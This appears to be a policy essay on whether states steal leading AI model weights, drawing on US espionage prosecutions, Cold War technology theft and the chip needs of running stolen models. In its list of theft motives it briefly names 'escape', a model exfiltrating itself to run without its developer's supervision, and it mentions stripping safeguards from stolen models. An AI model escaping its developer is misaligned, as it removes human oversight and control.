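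### Whether a state has stolen a leading model's weights

Nobody seems to have publicly established that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. RAND's examples of leaked weights, from Meta and Mistral, are not known to be thefts by a government. No published evidence lets outsiders check what anonymous insiders told Harris and Harris.

The strength of the evidence from the lack of publicly known thefts depends on how often such thefts would come out. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. If states had stolen weights five times, there would be a 59 percent chance that the public still knew of none. If they had done it 50 times, the chance would be only half a percent, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against regular theft. But if the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, 50 thefts would all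 stay hidden about 60 percent of the time. RAND's interviews suggest that the chance of exposure is low, so it would be rash to conclude that nobody has stolen a leading model.

### Bias in American prosecutions

The record of thefts by China has its own problems, because American prosecutors decide whom to charge and what to publicise. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to catch people stealing American technology for China. Counting the Initiative's cases as thefts would greatly overstate the number, because most of the charges, as Kim points out, did not even allege an attempt to steal. Many concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese connections. The legal scholar Rowe found that courts convicted almost all of the prosecuted professors of some crime, but none had been charged with economic espionage. Thomas reported for the American Institute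 of Physics that a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022 after prosecutors decided they could not prove them.

Kim avoided this problem by studying only people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding. He worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, and examined court filings from 1996 to 2020 in 190 cases with 276 defendants. Court records don't usually give ethnicity, so he inferred it from names. People of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of defendants up to 2008 and more than half from 2009. About a quarter of the defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of anything more serious than a false statement or a similar offence arising from the investigation, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. Kim treats these people as possibly innocent but acknowledges that prosecutors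 also drop cases for other reasons.

He also found that the department issued press releases about 83 percent of the 104 defendants with Chinese names in his sample, but only 51 percent of the 137 with Western names. Someone who relied on press releases would find about 86 defendants with Chinese names and 70 with Western names, and would wrongly conclude that more of the defendants had Chinese names.

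Fang and Li (2021) studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act in *Red Scare?*. According to SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, defendants with Chinese names faced more counts but were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. The share prices of companies that had allegedly lost secrets also reacted much less when the defendant was of Chinese descent. Investors, judging independently of prosecutors, may have thought those cases were weaker or less damaging.

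Mulvenon disputes this reading in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, arguing that Kim's method is flawed and that nationality, not ethnicity, explains the pattern. In his earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), Kim wrote that he could not rule out a real increase in spying by Chinese Americans. He also thought prosecutors might have good reasons to concentrate on theft for China.

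Even if prosecutors are biased, theft for China may still be common. Kim's figures imply that about 127 defendants were accused of stealing for someone in China. If a quarter of those accusations were false, about 95 would remain. Kim's results also do not contradict ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), which describes Chinese economic espionage as an organised system that uses hackers, insiders and collaborations that serve as cover for taking technology.

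Prosecutions also cover only a small part of what investigators look into. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes then-FBI director Christopher Wray as saying that the bureau opened a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours. That would be about 730 cases a year, whereas prosecutors charged about 16 people a year under the Economic Espionage Act in the first three years of the Trump administration. Many of Wray's cases probably have nothing to do with trade secrets, and opening a case doesn't prove a crime. But the gap is large enough that many thefts may never reach a court.

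Bias among American prosecutors probably inflates the recorded number of thefts by China, though by less than a factor of two on Kim's figures. The Chinese government's silence about its own losses could distort the comparison far more.

### Evidence that does not depend on the victim

A better measure might be to look for unexplained jumps in capability, since this would not require the victim to notice a theft and admit it. It would be reasonable to suspect theft if a Chinese developer suddenly mastered something that an American laboratory had done only in secret, and no published research or earlier attempts had led up to it. Testers could look for the same sign in American models. However, good research can also produce sudden progress. DeepSeek's gains in efficiency might have looked suspicious if it hadn't published its methods. This test would also miss a theft by an American agency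 that kept a stolen Chinese model for its own analysts, because no public model would improve.

American developers could also compare each new Chinese open-weight model with their own weights. A close match would be hard to explain without theft, though a thief could make the match less close by training the model further. Chinese developers can't run the same check on the leading American models, because those weights are private, so the method might detect theft by Chinese developers but miss theft by American ones.

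Defectors can describe what a spy agency received, including material its owner never noticed was stolen. But a defector may exaggerate to please his hosts, and he usually reveals only his own side's thefts. A Chinese intelligence officer who fled to the United States could say a great deal about what China had taken from OpenAI, but he might know nothing about what the NSA had taken from DeepSeek. The public would need an American leaker like Edward Snowden to learn about that.

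The files of the agency that stole the material are probably the best evidence, because officials wrote them for internal use and not to persuade the public. But an officer has reason to overstate the value of what he stole. Access may also be very uneven, since American agencies release some records on a schedule, while a closed state may reveal its files only after it collapses, as happened with East Germany.

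## Technology espionage between open and closed societies in the Cold War

The Cold War is the best-documented earlier case of technology theft between an open society and a closed one, because decrypted cables, defectors and opened archives have revealed much of what each side took. The Soviet Union took a great deal from the West, as the openness view predicts. But its most famous theft was from one of the most secret projects in American history, and it lost more than that view predicts for a closed society.

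### The atomic bomb

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The material covered methods of separating uranium, the layout of a plant and the implosion design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Moscow received the bomb design from two spies, so Soviet scientists could be confident that the FBI had not invented it. That mattered to the leaders of the Soviet programme, who had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

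The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, theft cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether theft saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is more plausible than the view that theft saved no time, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

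The theft lag was close to zero, because Moscow had the bomb design by the time the Americans tested it. The American lead still lasted four years because the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. The American government did not know that theft was shortening its lead. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The cap-on-leads argument requires both sides to expect theft, so this theft could not have made Washington value its monopoly less. The theft did not make Stalin more cautious either. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out.

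American openness is hard to blame for the spying itself. The Manhattan Project was a military secret, and fewer than one in a thousand of its employees spied for Moscow. But the project needed the best physicists, and many of the world's best sympathised with the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, was a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain. The project's security staff also spent time keeping it secret from Congress, because its director, General Leslie Groves, feared that politicians would cut off its funding.

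Openness did help Moscow in another way. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Soviet managers used it as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers and workers. Groves had allowed its release because he thought only the most technical details needed protection. His critics replied that a rival would save time just by learning the general outline of the American programme, and Gordin thinks they were mostly right. Stolen papers supplied some of what the report had deliberately left out.

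### The Farewell documents

In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell, who supplied 4,000 documents on how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. *The Farewell Dossier*, by Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, describes what they revealed. The KGB had set up a unit to steal science and technology in 1970, and it used the friendlier relations of that decade to place officers in visiting delegations. In one agricultural delegation of about 100 people, roughly a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up samples of metal. Leaders of the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to visit nearly every American computer and semiconductor company as well, which left the Defense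 Department no time to object.

That last trick was legal, and it is good evidence for the openness view, because American engineers probably could not have toured most of the Soviet computer industry at three days' notice. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected in the early 1970s that Moscow had a master plan, but intelligence officials dismissed the idea for lack of evidence. So a huge programme of theft ran for about a decade before its victims could document it, even though the United States talks openly about its losses.

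The American government published many of the details in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report is unsigned, but the CIA directed the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). Robert Gates, then in charge of the CIA's analysts, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, telling the recipient of a copy of the report that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

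According to the report, weapons designers in 12 Soviet industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. A central commission approved and funded the requests and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, East European spies or trade officials. Between 1976 and 1980 these collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. By the early 1980s Western material was helping more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year. Soviet officials thought that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years of development.

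About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached the Soviet Union each year were unclassified, and NASA papers helped it design a space shuttle very similar to the American one. But spies and smugglers supplied most of what Soviet officials valued. Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners met about 90 percent of the requests that officials considered most significant, and Western governments probably restricted about three-quarters of the most significant items in some way.

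These figures come from the Soviets' own files, but they still need care. The accounts disagree on how often the collectors succeeded. The 1985 report says they met about a third of requests each year, a later panel of experts says half over five years, and Weiss says two-thirds to three-quarters. These estimates may measure different things. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year and kept trying for the rest, they would meet about 70 percent within three years, which is within Weiss's range.

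The number of projects helped is even harder to interpret, because a project counts whether it received one useful document or a complete design. Soviet officials also had reason to exaggerate. The report concedes that managers tended to inflate the savings, but considers the totals conservative because they probably omit capital costs. In *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the later National Academies panel gave a similar warning about the Farewell papers and was unconvinced by a Pentagon study of what the acquisitions were worth. American officials also had a case to make. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, presented the 1985 report as proof that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union".

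The panel still thought the Soviet effort was massive and often effective, with espionage as its most important channel. But it found the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and apparently not catching up. Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones.

### What Washington got from a closed society

The Soviet Union hid its forces so well that many Americans twice wrongly believed it was pulling ahead. In the mid-1950s they feared a "bomber gap", and a few years later a "missile gap". In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country could photograph the other's military sites from the air. Moscow rejected the plan as a cover for spying. It had more to lose than Washington, since it could already learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and public records.

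Soviet travel bans and censorship could not stop the United States from photographing the country from above. U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a missile brought one down in May 1960, and their photographs showed far too few bombers to justify American alarm about the Soviet bomber force. The first successful satellite photographs followed that August. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, after earlier forecasts in the hundreds.

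Photographs could show the CIA how many aircraft the Soviet Union had, but the agency needed informants to learn how their radars worked, and Moscow was a very hard place to run them. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar institute, had to approach the agency several times. *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic, 2016), a review of a book about the case, recounts that CIA leaders who doubted the value of human spies had ordered the Moscow station to suspend its operations.

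Tolkachev photographed large numbers of secret documents on the radars and missiles of Soviet fighters until the KGB arrested him in 1985. In a September 1980 memo, the Defense Department called his information "instrumental in shaping the course of billions of dollars" of American research, according to Trench Art's *The Man Who Ruined the Soviet Warplane Industry*. Royden (2003), a CIA officer who drew on the agency's files, compares him in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* with an earlier source, Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s. Another source, Vetrov, volunteered to the French and worked inside the organisation that stole Western technology.

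The Soviet Union openly published some valuable knowledge that, like the Smyth Report, helped a rival without any theft. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in Moscow a method for calculating how an object's edges scatter radio waves. Soviet officials allowed this, apparently without seeing what the method could be used for. The US Air Force translated the work in 1971. A Lockheed engineer then used it in software that predicted how visible an aircraft would be to radar, and Lockheed later built the F-117 stealth aircraft.

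### Stealing to copy and stealing to counter

The Soviet Union often stole technology to copy it, while the United States mostly wanted to learn how to counter Soviet weapons. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor and even kept its part number. American engineers used Tolkachev's documents to make U.S. aircraft and weapons more effective against Soviet ones. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, complained that his analysts worked hard to understand Soviet weapons and then discovered that they were "ours", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*.

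Besides copying American technology, Soviet designers used papers on American fighters to plan how to jam the fighters' radars. The United States had less reason to copy because it was ahead in most fields. The Office of the Secretary of Defense report lists the Soviet Union as the world leader in only a few, such as chemical warfare and some laser research.

A country can use stolen secrets to copy a rival's technology, which shortens the rival's lead, or to counter it, which makes the lead less useful without shortening it. If China had the best AI model for hacking, for example, American spies could learn which weaknesses it exploits, and the US could fix them without acquiring the model. This kind of spying would help much less if China's lead were in a model that did AI research, because there would be no particular attack to block.

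### The Corson panel

By 1982 American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific papers, conferences and foreign visitors. The Defense Department and other sponsors paid for a panel of 19 scientists, executives and former officials, led by the physicist Dale Corson, to study the question. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), quotes a speech that anticipates the openness view. The speaker said Soviet spies exploited America's "soft underbelly", which included "our traditions of an open press and unrestricted access to knowledge".

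After secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, the panel concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damage. Officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that Moscow acquired, and that only "a small percentage" came through scientists and students. The agencies could not give the panel a specific case in which information from an American academic source had harmed national security. Some of the suspicious behaviour the agencies reported was spending too much time in the library, and the six panel members with the highest security clearance remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious by that standard.

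The panel admitted that its evidence was thin. American agencies had only recently begun to study the problem, and proving a loss meant tracing an idea from an American laboratory into a Soviet weapon. The CIA's later figures broadly support the panel's conclusion. Academic and other open collectors met about 20 percent of Soviet requests but only about 5 percent of the most significant ones. However, the panel was judging scientific communication, which is only one part of openness. It did not conclude that the trade fairs, company visits and government databases that Soviet collectors also used were harmless.

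Openness also benefited America. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, report that American scientists on exchange programmes brought back significant intelligence about Soviet military technology. More science flowed east than west, but the difference was about what they would expect given America's lead. This supports the view that the lead explains the imbalance, at least in basic science.

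The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". It argued that controls would slow American research, while a determined rival would find other sources, some of them beyond the reach of American law. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless all four of these conditions held:

1. The technology was developing fast, and little time separated the basic science from its application.
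2. It had direct military uses, or it had civilian and military uses and concerned methods of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

A secret method for training AI models would easily meet the first two conditions and might meet the third, but it would fail the fourth as soon as a Chinese laboratory discovered the same method. By the panel's reasoning, the case for protecting it is strong but may not last long.

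Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues for accepting slower research in exchange for secrecy. The two positions differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about the rival. A leader can tolerate many leaks if its rival takes years to turn stolen papers into working equipment, as the Soviet Union usually did, but far fewer if the rival needs only days.

### What carries over to AI

Stolen weights might be useful within days because a weights file, unlike a blueprint, is the finished product. The National Academies panel that studied the Farewell papers noted that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce a product at their own foreign factories, even with full access to the equipment and every detail of the process. Someone who steals weights can also test the model immediately, whereas Soviet physicists had to build a bomb to be sure of the design. Unlike the atomic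 lead, an AI lead could therefore shrink to little more than the time before the weights are stolen.

Quick tests would not catch everything, though. Weiss says the CIA used the Farewell documents to supply Soviet buyers with altered products, including faulty computer chips and flawed turbines for a gas pipeline. An American developer could similarly leave a model with a hidden flaw where a thief would find it.

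Algorithmic secrets are much more like the material that Soviet spies collected, since both are of little use without skilled people. American intelligence agencies told the Corson panel that they were particularly worried about the know-how visitors gained by taking part in research for long periods. The Soviet Union had few chances to gain this know-how, because it sent few researchers and watched them closely. China has had far more, since many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked in the United States.

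Atomic espionage also shows how a stolen method can defeat a control on materials. The Western allies tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union's low-grade ore was poorly suited to a simple uranium bomb but good enough for making plutonium, and Soviet scientists learned from the stolen implosion design how to use plutonium in a bomb. A stolen training method that needed fewer chips could weaken American export controls in the same way.

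The Cold War blocs traded little with each other, so Soviet collectors depended on embassies, delegations and front companies. One West German smuggler reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point. AI capabilities now cross borders through ordinary business, by distillation and the release of open-weight models. The Cold War record therefore probably understates how much can leak in both directions without espionage.

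The Cold War comparison may also overstate how well a closed country can protect its secrets. Tolkachev had to photograph paper documents in a city full of KGB officers, and the CIA could get them only by meeting him there. The NSA copied Huawei's source code over a network. Chinese AI developers also keep their weights and code on computers, so travel bans and police surveillance protect their secrets less than they protected those of Soviet radar designers. But satellites are less useful against AI than they were against bombers and missiles, because they can show how large a Chinese data centre is but not how good the model running inside it is.

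## Whether openness or leadership explains the one-way flow

The United States was both open and technologically ahead during the Cold War, so we can't tell from that period which of the two caused its technology to leak to Moscow. The same confounding occurs in AI today. American developers are easier to visit, hire from and buy than Chinese ones, and their best models are about six and a half months ahead. Evidence of another hundred thefts from American AI companies would not settle the question, because it would fit both explanations equally well.

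Which explanation is right matters most if China takes the lead, because the flow would then reverse if leadership drives it but not if openness does. It also affects what American security can achieve now. If leadership drives the flow, the only sure way for the United States to stop being a target is to give up its lead.

### How identical rivals can end up with a one-way flow

Secrets can flow in one direction even when neither side has better security. Amir and Wooders (2000), in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures*, study two firms that start out identical. Each firm first decides how much research to do on lowering its production costs, and then the two compete for customers. Knowledge leaks only from the firm that did more research to the firm that did less. They prove that the firms always choose different amounts of research, so one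 becomes an innovator and the other an imitator.

A simplified example shows why the two firms can't stay equal. Suppose both have done the same amount of research, and half of any advantage leaks to the firm that is behind. One more unit of research lowers a firm's costs, which is worth $2 million to it. If its rival's costs fell by the same amount, the firm would lose $1 million because it would face a cheaper competitor.

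- If a firm does one unit more than its rival, it gains $2 million but loses $0.5 million because half the improvement leaks. The extra unit is worth $1.5 million.
- If it does one unit less than its rival, it gives up $2 million but gets half of that back through the leak. Skipping the unit costs it only $1 million.

So a firm will want to do more research if a unit costs less than $1.5 million, and less if it costs more than $1 million. Every price meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one firm always has a reason to change how much research it does. At $1.2 million, for example, the firm that gets ahead gains by doing more research, and the firm that falls behind gains by doing even less. This continues until further research becomes too expensive for the innovator.

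Garcia, Amir and Malgorzata (2010) show in *Symmetry-Breaking in Two-player Games via Strategic Substitutes and Diagonal Nonconcavity* that the same thing happens in a wide class of games between two identical players. Roughly, it happens when matching the rival is worse than doing a bit more or a bit less, and when more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for the other.

Amir and Wooders assume, rather than prove, that knowledge flows from leaders to followers. Given this assumption, they show that a lasting division into innovator and imitator requires no difference in security, law or culture. This refutes the argument that a one-way flow must mean one side is easier to penetrate, but it doesn't show that openness is unimportant between the United States and China.

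The assumption is also doubtful for AI. It makes sense when research is a single quantity, because then the firm that has done less research knows nothing the other doesn't. But AI research consists of many techniques, and a developer whose best model is behind may still be ahead in one of them, as DeepSeek was in training efficiency. Knowledge could then leak both ways.

Later work shows that this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Endogenous heterogeneity in duopoly with deterministic one-way spillovers* (Gama, Maret and Masson, 2018) finds the same division into innovator and imitator when chance plays no part in how much leaks, and finds that the imitator may do better than the innovator. But in *Endogenous R&D symmetry in linear duopoly with one-way spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2005), firms choose when to invest, and knowledge leaks only from the firm that invests first.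 The only stable outcome is that both invest at the same time and nothing leaks. *Endogenous Asymmetry and Cooperative R&D in Linear Duopoly with Spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2009) uses a standard model with simple demand and costs, and finds that firms can end up unequal only if research is productive enough compared with the benefits of imitation.

### British textile technology

We can't tell from theory which cause matters more in practice, so we need cases in which the leader was closed or the open country was behind. Britain during the Industrial Revolution may be an example of a closed leader, because it led in textiles and used laws to try to keep its technology at home.

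In 1719 the British government banned craftsmen from emigrating to France or any other rival country, and penalised anyone who tried to entice them. There were few reliable textbooks, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer, according to an extract from a history published by Grove Atlantic. At first the government worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After the middle of the century, foreign spies turned to textiles, and new laws also banned the export of tools and machinery.

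The French state organised some of this spying. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by the European industrial heritage network ERIH, describes how John Holker, who was born near Manchester, worked for the French government for decades. He collected samples of English tools and products and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

From the 1780s, Americans set up societies to encourage skilled workers to immigrate. The best-known of these immigrants was Samuel Slater, a former apprentice to a pioneer of the British textile industry. He memorised the designs of the machinery, so customs officers could not have found them, and emigrated at 21. He built a family business that eventually owned 13 spinning mills.

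France, an absolute monarchy when Holker began, and the United States, a young republic, both took technology from Britain. So a country does not have to be closed to take a leader's secrets, which supports the leadership view.

It is less clear that the leader was really closed, because Britain was quite open in practice despite its legal bans. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to study the bans between 1780 and 1843, and finds that they became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials responsible. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance.

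The British case is therefore good evidence that followers will try to take a closed leader's technology, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. China's government can require a researcher to get approval before travelling and can monitor what he sends abroad, whereas Georgian Britain could do nothing comparable.

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 2012) found that entrepreneurs in the Philadelphia region acquired only parts of the new British technology. Markets and technical limits influenced their choices, as did efforts to help or block them.

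### Chinese batteries

Batteries are a better test for the present, because China leads the United States in making them. On 9 October 2025, China's Commerce Ministry announced export controls on lithium battery technologies, materials and manufacturing equipment. It said the controls were meant to protect national security and meet obligations to prevent the spread of weapons, according to pv magazine's *China imposes new export controls on lithium ion battery tech* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence for some batteries, for the artificial graphite used in their negative electrodes, and for the equipment and know-how to make both.

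The controls have not yet taken effect. China suspended them on 7 November 2025, the day before they were due to start, in return for similar concessions from the United States (Lau, 2025, *China Suspends Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials*). A year later, China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

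On the leadership view, a country will start to guard a technology once it is ahead, and China did so with batteries. But China traded the controls away within a month, which it probably would not have done if it mainly wanted to keep its battery secrets. It seems to have wanted something to bargain with at least as much as secrecy.

There is also some evidence that Western companies now seek battery technology from China. In 2023 Ford announced that it would make batteries in Michigan using technology licensed from CATL, a Chinese manufacturer. The leadership view predicts this reversal, but CATL agreed to the license, so the deal was not leakage and doesn't show that Americans could have taken the same knowledge without China's consent.

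The test would become more useful if the controls took effect. American companies would then have to get the newest Chinese methods illicitly, develop their own or do without. Convictions in Chinese courts of engineers who sold battery secrets to American buyers would support the leadership view. A lack of reported cases would be harder to interpret, since China might keep such cases quiet.

### Leaks between rivals under similar rules

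Another way to separate the causes is to look at rivals that are about equally open. If secrets still flow mainly from the leader to the follower, a difference in openness can't be the reason.

South Korea and Taiwan are both democracies with large chip industries that export to the world. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, from working for Samsung, TSMC's Korean rival, until the end of that year. TSMC had accused him of passing on its trade secrets. In the United States, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, stole a trade secret before he left to start a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020. Google was one of the leaders in self-driving cars, and Uber was trying to catch up.

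In the trade-secret prosecutions that Kim studied, almost as many defendants had allegedly stolen for Americans as for someone in China. The alleged thefts for Americans did not depend on any difference between countries. However, Kim did not record whether the victim was ahead of the recipient, and one engineer's choice of employer is weak evidence of which way most knowledge flows.

In *Spillover Asymmetry and Why It Matters*, Knott, Posen and Wu (2009) tested the direction of flow more systematically, in 50 banking markets. Their results fit the idea that the amount of outside knowledge available differs from firm to firm, rather than the idea that all innovations go into a common pool that gives every bank in a market the same amount. This supports part of what Amir and Wooders assumed. But banks guard their methods for working more efficiently much less closely than a leading AI company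 guards its training methods.

Other research counts against the view that leadership alone explains the one-way flow. *Innovation catalysts* (Crescenzi, Dyevre and Neffke, 2020) uses nearly forty years of patents from around the world to study what happens when a foreign multinational starts doing research in a region. Local innovation rises, but less when the multinational is a technological leader. So leaders may have the most to teach and still leak less than companies behind them. Perhaps they guard their knowledge better, or local firms learn more easily from a company only slightly ahead.

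Shi (2026) suggests a further reason, which is that leading firms prefer research specific to their own business, while followers rely more on general innovations that help them absorb outside knowledge. A leader's secrets may then be less useful to others than we would expect from its position. That seems less likely in AI, where a better training method can work for any developer with enough chips.

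### Sorting the cases

The table sorts cases by the position of the side that owned the technology.

| Owner of the technology | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | The US in AI today; the US in most Cold War technology; TSMC and Google against their rivals | Britain in textiles, at least in law; China in batteries, if its controls take effect |
| Behind | The US in batteries today; the US in textiles before about 1800 | Soviet fighter radars; China's unreleased AI models today |

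Under either explanation, an open leader would leak a lot and a closed follower would leak little, so those cases can't show which explanation is right. Open followers and closed leaders can. If openness explains the flow, open followers should leak a lot and closed leaders little, and if leadership explains it, the opposite should hold.

Evidence is scarcest for closed countries that lead and open countries that are behind. Britain was not closed enough in practice to be a good test, and the Chinese battery controls are suspended. There is hardly any documented theft from open countries that are behind. They may have little worth stealing, which would favour the leadership view, or historians may only have paid them less attention.

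The record on closed followers fits neither view well. The Soviet Union was both closed and behind in most technology, yet the United States obtained Tolkachev's radar documents. It valued them highly because it wanted to counter Soviet weapons rather than copy them.

One feasible test would be to record which country led in the relevant field at the time of each of the 224 cases on CSIS's list. If Chinese spies kept taking American battery or solar technology after China had moved ahead, openness would look more important. If those thefts faded while thefts of chip technology continued, leadership would look more important. The test would avoid much of the disclosure problem, because the United States is the victim in every case.

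### When both causes matter

Theft requires both motive and opportunity. A rival's lead gives a country a reason to steal, and the rival's openness gives it the chance, so the effect of each may depend on the other.

Suppose spies make 100 attempts a year on a country that is ahead and 20 on one that is behind. Half the attempts succeed against an open country, and one in ten against a closed one. If the United States is open and ahead while China is closed and behind, the United States suffers 50 thefts a year and China suffers 2. Openness and leadership each contribute a factor of five to this 25-to-1 ratio, but an observer might attribute all of it to American openness.

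If China then took the lead, spies would make 100 attempts on China and 20 on the United States, and each country would suffer 10 thefts a year. The flow would become even rather than reverse. Theft would come closer to limiting both countries' leads equally, though China would still lose only a fifth as many secrets as the United States had lost while it was ahead. With real figures, either country could lose more secrets than the other.

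### What closing up would cost

Openness may also be one reason a country leads. American AI companies recruit researchers from around the world and pay for their work with money from foreign customers and investors. The regions that Crescenzi and colleagues studied gained from letting in foreign companies, rising an average of 14 percentiles in the global innovation rankings within five years of those companies starting research there.

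If openness helps a country lead, the two causes are even harder to separate, because open countries will tend to be ahead. That may be partly why there are so few cases of open followers. But leading can also make a country less open. Britain tightened its laws as its textile industry pulled ahead, and China drafted its battery and AI controls after its own technology had become worth protecting.

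Many British industrialists opposed the bans on exporting machinery, partly because the bans shrank the market for their products and encouraged other countries to work harder on their own machines (Grace's Guide, *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*). American chip makers make similar complaints about export controls today.

A country considering closing up has to compare the lead it would keep by stopping leakage with the lead it would lose by giving up the benefits of openness. Suppose an open United States would be eight months ahead without leakage, but leakage takes away three of those months. A closed United States would leak nothing but would be only four months ahead, because it had turned away foreign researchers and customers. In this example, the United States would have a longer lead if it stayed open, at five months instead of four.

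Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and with different numbers, closing would be the better choice. How much a country loses also depends on what it closes. A company that tells only a few dozen employees how its newest training method works loses some speed, but it can still hire from abroad and sell to foreign customers. A ban on foreign researchers would do far more harm, and an American employee could still copy the files.

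## What stolen weights are worth to a country short of chips

American export controls on AI chips raise the value of stolen weights in one way and lower it in another. A country that can't buy enough chips struggles to train a leading model, so stolen weights save it more than they would save a country with plenty. But the thief needs chips to run and improve the stolen model, so a shortage limits what it can do with the weights. Which effect is larger depends on what the thief wants the model for, because some uses take about a dozen chips and others take hundreds of thousands.

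### How many chips one copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to load its weights into the chips' own fast memory. American developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, but suppose one has 2 trillion parameters, each stored as one byte. Its weights then take up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip, released in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them can hold the weights. A working system needs somewhat more, because each conversation also takes up memory.

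Chinese chips would also work. The larger version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip, has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them could hold the model. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 each, so the set would cost about $280,000. By comparison, training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Chip controls therefore hardly hinder a thief who wants to run only one copy.

### What a thief would do with the weights

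In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee considers seven possible motives and thinks two of them are weak. Selling access to a stolen model would not be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices. A thief would also learn little about AI research, since weights reveal a model's architecture but not much about how its developer trained it. The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because it might repeat their contents if asked.

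The other motives on his list are:

- removing the safeguards and using the model for surveillance or weapons development
- selling it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million
- getting a model before its release and using it to speed up AI research
- publishing it out of a belief in open software
- escape, where the thief is the model itself and wants to run without its developer's supervision

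Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have a high resale value if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up research. If such a model made OpenAI's research five times as fast, he argues, it could do the same for a thief's research. But that assumes the thief has enough chips to use the model as intensively as OpenAI does.

For China, studying the model takes the fewest chips. With one copy, analysts could measure its abilities and look for weaknesses.

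Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one that needs far fewer chips per user is probably the best way for a country short of chips to spread the benefit of a theft. Distillation takes little extra compute. At RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 20 billion tokens, as many as Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3, would cost less than $100,000. The thief would also get the reasoning traces and word probabilities that paying customers never see, and no classifier would block its requests.

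A cyber operation might use a hundred copies of the model, which would need about 1,500 H200s, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. For military analysis, the number of copies depends on how much there is to read. One copy could summarise a day's intelligence reports, but reading every intercepted message might take thousands.

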